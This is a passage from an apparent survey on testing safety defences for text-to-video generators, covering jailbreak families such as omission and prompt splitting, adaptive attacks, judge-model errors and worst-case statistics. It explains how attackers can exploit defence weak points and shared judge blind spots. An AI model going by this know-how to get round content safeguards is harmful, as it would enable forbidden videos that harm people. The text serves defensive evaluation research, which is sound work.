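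Defences that draw on a pool of examples could fail for a related reason. T2VShield looks up harmful examples mostly by their wording, so an unfamiliar kind of request may bring up examples of a different harm and lead the language model to remove the wrong thing. T2VShield's results show no sign of this failure, as they are similar on T2VSafetyBench and on SafeWatch, the source of its pool. But nobody has tested for it by leaving one kind of attack or harm out of the pool.

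The evidence on video length is also incomplete. Zou and colleagues accept that TrajShield's three states may be too coarse for long videos. Its good results on splitting and omission come from short clips, and none of the papers on TrajShield, T2VShield and SafeCA reports success rates for different clip lengths.

Zou's team also writes that T2VShield's components "fail to account for temporally emergent risks", but they inferred this from its design without running it. The inference is reasonable for the rewriting step, which is not instructed to predict what happens next. It is less convincing for the video check, which could detect a fight that the prompt never mentioned.

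SafeCA is probably weak against jailbreaks that produce normal attention patterns. Liang and colleagues published no attention measurements for DACA's prompts, so it is unclear whether SafeCA's success against them came from detecting abnormal attention.

An analysis by category gives more information about harm that unfolds over time. Prompts for misinformation and temporal risks succeeded less often than prompts for pornography or violence, but they still produced a long tail of failures. Temporal prompts in T2VSafetyBench mostly state the harmful sequence, so these results do not supply the missing result for SafeCA against omission attacks.

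### Weak generators can hide weak defences

An attack that fails because the generator cannot follow the prompt makes the defence look better than it is.

The *SafeGen-Bench* results show how much this can matter. The third column below gives the average unsafety score, from 0 to 100, that GPT-4o gave to videos in the self-harm category when no filter was used. Llama Guard blocked 9% of the altered prompts in the table. Multiplying the score by the share of prompts that passed the filter gives a rough score for the defended system, assuming blocked prompts were as harmful on average as the rest.

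| Generator | Prompts | Score without filter | Passed the filter | Estimated score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | original | 70.8 | 65% | 46.0 |
| CogVideoX | altered | 32.0 | 91% | 29.1 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | original | 36.4 | 65% | 23.7 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | altered | 37.7 | 91% | 34.3 |

On CogVideoX, the defended system seems safer against the altered prompts, although the filter caught far fewer of them. On Open-Sora-Plan, with the same filter and prompts, it seems less safe. The reason seems to be how well each generator followed the altered prompts. CogVideoX's quality score, which measures how well a video matches its prompt, fell from 70.0 to 60.6 with the altered prompts, while Open-Sora-Plan's rose slightly, from 65.6 to 67.5. An operator who tested the filter only on CogVideoX might conclude that it generalised, and then find it much less useful after upgrading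 to a generator that followed the altered prompts.

The DACA result in the SafeCA paper should be read with the same caution. With SafeCA in place, DACA had the lowest attack success rate, but even without a defence it had succeeded less than half as often as the other methods. The generator may have handled DACA's prompts poorly, or disguising the prompts may have removed some of the harmful content along with the suspicious wording.

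Researchers can reduce this problem by testing a defence only on prompts that produce a harmful video without it, as Pang's team did for Latent Variable Defense. But generation is partly random, so some of those prompts will fail on a second run even without the defence. A fair test would therefore rerun the selected prompts on the undefended generator and compare the attack success rate in that run with the rate under the defence.

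### Attacks and defences by the same authors

Some defences were tested against attacks that their authors helped develop. Four of TrajShield's seven authors, including the first author, also worked on SPARK, the omission method in its test. Three of SafeCA's six authors also worked on T2V-OptJail. T2VShield shares five authors with T2V-OptJail, but its paper does not report a test against that attack.

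This overlap is reasonable, because people who understand an attack are well placed to design a defence and to run the attack properly. But an attack that influenced a defence cannot show that the defence generalises to unseen attacks. SPARK appeared in 2025, before TrajShield, and both deal with harm that the generator adds as a scene unfolds. TrajShield's only result for omission therefore tests a problem its authors already knew well. Its tests with DACA, Ring-A-Bell and SceneSplit are more independent, because those methods share no authors with it.

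The published results show no obvious sign that a defence works better against its own team's attack. SafeCA removed 59% of harmful videos produced with T2V-OptJail, its own team's attack, and 63% to 68% of those produced with the three attacks by other authors. TrajShield's known rates for SPARK, also its own team's attack, fall within the range for the other attacks. A separate team could settle the question for omission attacks by writing its own prompts without SPARK and running them with and without TrajShield.

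### Average and worst case

Even if every cell in the coverage table had a reliable rate, operators would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jailbreaks from one family succeed 10% of the time against a defence and those from another succeed 50% of the time. In a test with nine prompts from the first family for every one from the second, the average is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%.

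An attacker who knows which family of prompts works better can use it and succeed 50% of the time. One who doesn't know can try a prompt from each family and, if the attempts are independent, has a 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% chance of at least one success. The 14% success rate applies only to attackers who pick prompts in the same proportions as the test.

More generally, if R_f is the success rate for family f and w_f is its share of the test, the two measures are

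average = Σ w_f R_f and worst case = max R_f.

Changing the mix of prompts changes the average success rate even if the defence is no better or worse. T2VShield's main result, an overall rate of 17.2%, could therefore include a much higher rate for attack prompts. In the full T2VSafetyBench, 14.6% of the prompts came from attack methods. If the test sample had the same mix and 10% of the other prompts succeeded, about 59% of the attack prompts would have succeeded. This is only an illustration, because the actual mix is unknown and the team describes its sample as adversarial. Separate rates for each prompt source would show how well the defence works against attack prompts.

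The average still helps estimate how many harmful videos ordinary traffic will produce, if the test resembles that traffic. The worst case matters more for deliberate misuse. SafeCA's five sources have an average rate of 19.3% and a highest rate of 24.33%, a fairly small gap. But the highest rate among tested families is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. If splitting or omission worked better against SafeCA, its worst case would be above 24.33%, and no published result shows by how much.

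## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts to it

An attacker who has read how a defence works can look for its weak points. This threat differs from a new attack family developed without that defence in mind, and a defence can withstand one but fail against the other.

Write M_F for a generator M with a defence F attached. A test on an unfamiliar attack family measures

R_new = Pr[ M_F(p) ∈ V_unsafe ], with p drawn from P_new,

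where P_new is the distribution of prompts from that family. These prompts would be the same if F did not exist. An adaptive test looks for the most successful attacker in a permitted group:

R_adaptive = max over a in A(F, q) of Pr[ a obtains a video in V_unsafe ].

The group A(F, q) contains attackers who know F and may submit up to q prompts. If the developers change F, these attackers change their prompts too.

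R_adaptive can be high even when R_new is low, because prompts written without regard to F hit its weak points only by chance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an adversary who searches for it may find it.

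The reverse inference fails in practice because real tests cover only the attackers that someone has built, although in theory R_adaptive covers R_new, since an attacker without limits could try every attack family. For example, if an adaptive attack only rewords openly harmful requests, a defence that blocks it may still fail against omission, where the prompt names no harm.

### From image classifiers to language models

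The standard for adaptive tests comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs (usually images) altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack begins only after the defence is complete, and only the threat model (the stated assumptions about the attacker) limits what the attacker may do. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. If the developers then change the defence, the next attack must take the changes into account.

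Carlini and colleagues turned this idea into detailed guidance. They say a defence paper should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise no experiment can properly contradict its claims. They call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", and warn against testing only with attacks used in training or treating several nearly identical attacks as a varied set. They also warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their checklist.

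By 2020, nearly all new defences against adversarial examples came with an adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of these defences and defeated them all. A common fault in the original tests was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. Readers of a paper that reports an "adaptive attack" therefore need to know what the attack was adapted to. Tramèr and colleagues argued that the original tests were too weak to support the claims made for the thirteen defences, but they did not claim that the ideas behind those defences were worthless.

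Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences they tested, the majority of which had originally reported rates near zero. They criticised the original tests for reusing fixed collections of prompts that had worked on earlier models, or for running a general-purpose attack with a small budget and without adapting it to the defence. That criticism applies to video as well, although the paper's results don't give a failure rate for any video defence.

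T2VShield, TrajShield and SafeCA raise a further difficulty because they respond separately to each request. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) examines classifier defences that also adjust themselves while in use, and finds them harder to evaluate than static ones. Attacks developed for static defences may not work on them, so a defence can look strong only because the attack was unsuitable. The paper recommends designing attacks for the specific defence and checking that the defended system is more robust than the underlying model.

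### What the three video papers tested

Liang and colleagues tested T2VShield only with fixed prompts, although their threat model allows the attacker to refine them. The only search against a defended model is the word-swapping in the adversarial-training baseline. They also assume that the attacker knows nothing about the filtering, which falls short of the 2019 standard and is hard to justify for a defence whose components are public.

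Zou and colleagues also tested TrajShield with fixed prompts. They do not specify in the main text what the attacker knows about the defence or how many attempts the attacker gets.

The SafeCA experiments come closest to an adaptive test, but their attacks were not adapted to SafeCA itself. Liang and colleagues adapted three existing methods to video generators and added T2V-OptJail, which optimises its prompts for diffusion models. The main text does not describe running any of these methods against a generator with SafeCA switched on. The optimised prompts should therefore be hard for an undefended generator to resist, but they need not be the hardest ones for SafeCA. The paper's formal objective has the same limitation, because it minimises risk over a distribution of attack prompts, P_adv, that stays the same whichever defence the operator chooses.

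### What the attacker knows

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works (Kerckhoffs' principle). Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace and users cannot extract it by querying the system. A video detector that chooses new random frames for every clip could meet both conditions. A fixed list of forbidden words meets the second condition poorly, because users can infer something about its contents from every refusal.

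An attacker's knowledge of a defence is separate from their access to the system. For a hosted service, the most useful test gives the attacker full knowledge of the design but only a customer's access, which means submitting prompts and looking at the results. This access should match the real service, so if the service tells users why it refused a request, the test attacker should get those explanations too.

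The threat model also determines which attacks count as evidence against the defence. An attack that uses a starting image does not refute a claim about text prompts, though it may be important to an operator.

An adaptive test should then concentrate on the assumption that the defence most depends on:

| Defence | Assumption to test |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | Harmful requests contain listed words |
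| Toxicity classifier | Harmful requests resemble the abusive messages it learned from |
| Retraining | The generator has lost the harmful content, and not just its response to familiar prompts |
| T2VShield | The language model understands a prompt's purpose and notices when its own rewrite is unsafe |
| TrajShield | The language model foresees the harm that this generator would add |
| SAFREE, VideoEraser | The operator's list of concepts covers the harm |
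| SafeCA | Harmful prompts produce abnormal attention |
| Latent Variable Defense | Harmful videos resemble those in its training data |
| SafeWatch | The chosen frames show the harm, and the written policy covers it |
| Commercial services | Later checks catch what earlier ones miss |

The last assumption can make a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt filter misses 20% of harmful requests and a video check misses 10% of the resulting videos. If the misses are unrelated, 2% get through both. If every video the video check misses comes from a request the prompt filter also missed, 10% get through. Testing the two checks separately cannot distinguish these cases, so the attacker has to face the whole system at once. Tramèr and colleagues add that a complicated defence often depends on only one or two of its components, which is a reason to examine the components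 individually as well.

### What counts as a success

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it causes a wrong label, which a program can check. Success is harder to define for a jailbreak of a video generator. T2VShield requires that the prompt gets past the text filter and that at least one frame is harmful. An attacker would usually also want the video to show what the prompt was meant to obtain, and the harmful content to last long enough to matter.

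These extra conditions suit a test of how useful the system is to an attacker, but an operator needs the rate of all forbidden videos released. If a defence turns a request for a stabbing into a fistfight, the attacker has not got the intended scene, but the operator may still have released a video that breaks its rules. Zou and colleagues' judge checks for the kind of harm the prompt was meant to produce. Read strictly, that criterion would count a video as safe if the defence had replaced one kind of harm with another. Each added condition can only lower the rate, so results from papers that use different definitions cannot be compared directly.

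Requiring the harm to last for a minimum time sensibly excludes brief rendering faults, but one explicit frame may be enough to break a rule. The billboard video with the split swear word has no harmful frame whose duration a judge could measure. Recording how long the harm lasts would be more informative than setting a fixed minimum.

The model that judges whether an attack succeeded should have no part in the defence, because a harmful video that exploits a shared blind spot would get past the defence and then be counted as safe. When T2VShield and TrajShield tested GPT-4o as the rewriting model, they apparently also used it to grade the videos made from its rewrites.

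A judge's mistakes also accumulate when an attacker can try repeatedly. Take a judge that wrongly flags 2.7% of harmless videos, roughly the error rate in Cao and colleagues' study of streaming video. If its errors were independent, a perfectly safe system would appear to fail within ten tries

1 − 0.973¹⁰ ≈ 24%

of the time. An attack that uses the judge's score as feedback could make this worse, because it would favour videos that fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure that they had not exploited weaknesses in the scoring. A video study should do the same, and people should also watch a random sample of the apparent failures, since the judge can miss harm as well as imagine it.

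### The number of tries

A single attack success rate usually describes one try per prompt, but a determined user will try more than once. If each try succeeded independently with probability 0.17, about T2VShield's main result on Open-Sora, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 84%.

In practice, repeated tries are not independent, because a defence may treat the same prompt the same way every time and some forbidden scenes are harder to obtain than others. In the extreme case, 17% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, so trying each prompt ten times still succeeds for only 17% of them.

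Most cases of plain repetition should lie between these two figures. If s is a prompt's own chance of success on each try, the share of prompts that succeed within k tries is

1 − E[(1 − s)ᵏ],

where E is the average over prompts. This can never exceed 1 − (1 − E[s])ᵏ, which is the figure for independent tries. In Cao and colleagues' frame-order experiment, independence would have turned the success rate of 12.5% per video into 41.4% within four attempts, but the measured figure was 32.7%.

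This upper limit does not apply to an attacker who learns from each failure, because later tries may have a better chance than the first. Suspending suspicious accounts has the opposite effect, making the attacker less likely to succeed. Neither effect can be calculated from the success rate on a single try, so a test has to give the attacker feedback and measure how often the attacker succeeds.

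Researchers disagree about how large the attacker's budget should be, or at least set it for different purposes. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to beat. They argue that a defence that takes a cluster of processors a day to beat offers a very different kind of protection from cryptography. An operator of a video service may reasonably also care how much computation and how many attempts an attack takes, since each attempt can require a full generation and the service can count requests.

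A curve showing the attack's success rate after one, ten and a hundred tries would serve both purposes. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar curve for image classifiers, where the budget is how much the attacker may change the image. Producing the curve for video would take substantial but manageable computing. A hundred tries for each of 280 prompts means 28,000 requests. At T2VShield's 17 seconds per request, the defence alone would need about 132 hours on one H100 processor, or less than a day on eight. Generating the videos would take additional computing.

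### Sample size and the worst case

T2VShield's 17.2% comes from 280 prompts. If they were a random sample with one result each, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.172 × 0.828 / 280) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 percentage points, which gives a range from about 13% to 22%. The margin covers only the luck of drawing these prompts and not others from the same source. It does not cover an attacker who chooses prompts because they work.

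The sample contains 20 prompts for each of the 14 categories. At the same failure rate of 17%, the margin of error for one category is about 16.5 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about one in three. Even a perfect score is weak evidence, because a defence that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 20 prompts.

Small samples especially distort the worst case, because the highest of several noisy results is likely to be too high. If the true rate were exactly 17.2% in all 14 categories, there would still be about an 82% chance that at least one category showed 30% or more. A researcher who finds a bad category or attack family should therefore measure it again with new prompts before reporting it as the worst case. At this rate, a margin of error of five percentage points requires about 220 prompts per family.

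Attack families can also be combined in a way that separate rates conceal. Imagine a test with 100 forbidden scenes, where one family of prompts obtains 20 of them and another family obtains a different 20. The highest rate for any family is 20%, but an attacker who tries both obtains 40 scenes. *Obfuscated Gradients* and Carlini and colleagues both recommend counting the best attack on each target:

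average over x of [ max over a of S(a, x) ] ≥ max over a of [ average over x of S(a, x) ],

where S(a, x) is 1 if attack a obtains scene x and 0 otherwise. The left side is the better worst-case figure, as long as the report adds up the tries spent on all the attacks.

### Holding out attack families and checking failed attacks

To test whether a defence generalises across attacks, its developers have to withhold a whole family of attacks until its design is final. For T2VShield, that means removing the family's prompts from the example pool and from any test used to choose settings. SafeCA's developers would need to leave out the same family's prompts when selecting steps and blocks. TrajShield stores no attack examples, but its developers could still draw on a familiar family when writing the language model's instructions or setting the risk threshold, so an outside team would be better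 placed to supply the unseen prompts. Repeating the test with a different family withheld each time would show whether one good result was a fluke.

A failed attack needs checking too, because the attacker may have made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues suggest running the same attack on a similar model without the defence, and on a deliberately broken one. If the attack also fails there, its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence works. An adaptive attack that does worse than fixed prompts also suggests a mistake, since the attacker could have used the fixed prompts.

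Such checks are much easier with the original code. Carlini and colleagues report that researchers in one earlier review spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. For video, the code should come with the rewriting model's exact version, its instructions and all thresholds. Otherwise, a second team may test a different defence under the same name.

### Harmless requests at the same settings

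The test also has to include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a boxing match, a surgical training film or an argument that ends in a handshake, run with the same settings as the attacks.

For defences that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how many legitimate inputs are rejected at each threshold. T2VShield and TrajShield can rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, so their evaluations would also need to count the harmless prompts they rewrote. These counts matter most after an adaptive attack has succeeded, because the easiest repair is often a stricter threshold, which may stop that attack but also block more legitimate videos. Changing the threshold also creates a new version of the defence, so the developers have to test it again with both the harmless prompts and the adaptive attack.
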